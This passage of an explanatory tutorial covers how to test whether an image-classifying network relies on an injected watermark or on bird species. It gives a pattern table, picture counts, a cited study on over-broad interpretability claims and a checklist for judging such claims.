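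| Bird only | B | A | A | "The species decided the answer, and the watermark made no difference." |
| Either suffices | B | B | A | "The network used both, and either one was enough for the answer 'B'." |
| Both needed | A | A | A | "The network used both, and it answered 'B' only when both were present." |
| Neither | B | B | B | "Neither the watermark nor the species decided the answer, so something else did." |

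In the last row, "something else" could be the background, a trace of the editing software or a general tendency to answer "B".

A single network can show all five patterns on different pictures, so the experimenter should count the pictures that show each one. For network 1, the counts are 356 for the bird only, 70 for either, 54 for both, 8 for the watermark only and 7 for neither. The watermark matters in 70 + 54 + 8 = 132 of the 495 pictures. Removing it without replacing the bird would have revealed only 62 of these, because in the other 70 the bird was enough. Redundancy like this can distort the results of any test that changes one feature at a time.

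The wording in the table is deliberately narrow. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims about the inner workings of models, taken from 50 papers. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, and they attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. One of their examples is the step from "changing this part changes the behaviour" to "this part is the mechanism", which ignores other parts that might produce the same behaviour.

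The experimenter could make a similar mistake with the plain backgrounds. The watermark is usually enough to make network 1 answer "B" when there is no bird, but this doesn't mean that the network needs the watermark to recognise species B.

### A checklist for judging a claim

These questions help to judge someone else's claim that a network uses an injected feature:

- Did the researchers change the feature in the inputs of the network they are describing, or did they rely on its accuracy, a decoder, a saliency map or a different network?
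- How accurate is a network trained without the feature, or with a placebo version of it?
- Did they both add the feature where it was missing and remove it where it was present, and did they report each class separately?
- Was the missing feature itself evidence for one of the labels?
- Did an edit of the same size, without the feature, have a much smaller effect?
- Did they change the main alternative features too, both separately and together with the injected one?
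- How many networks did they train, and how much did the results vary?
- Does the conclusion name the exact feature, the pictures and the share of answers that changed?
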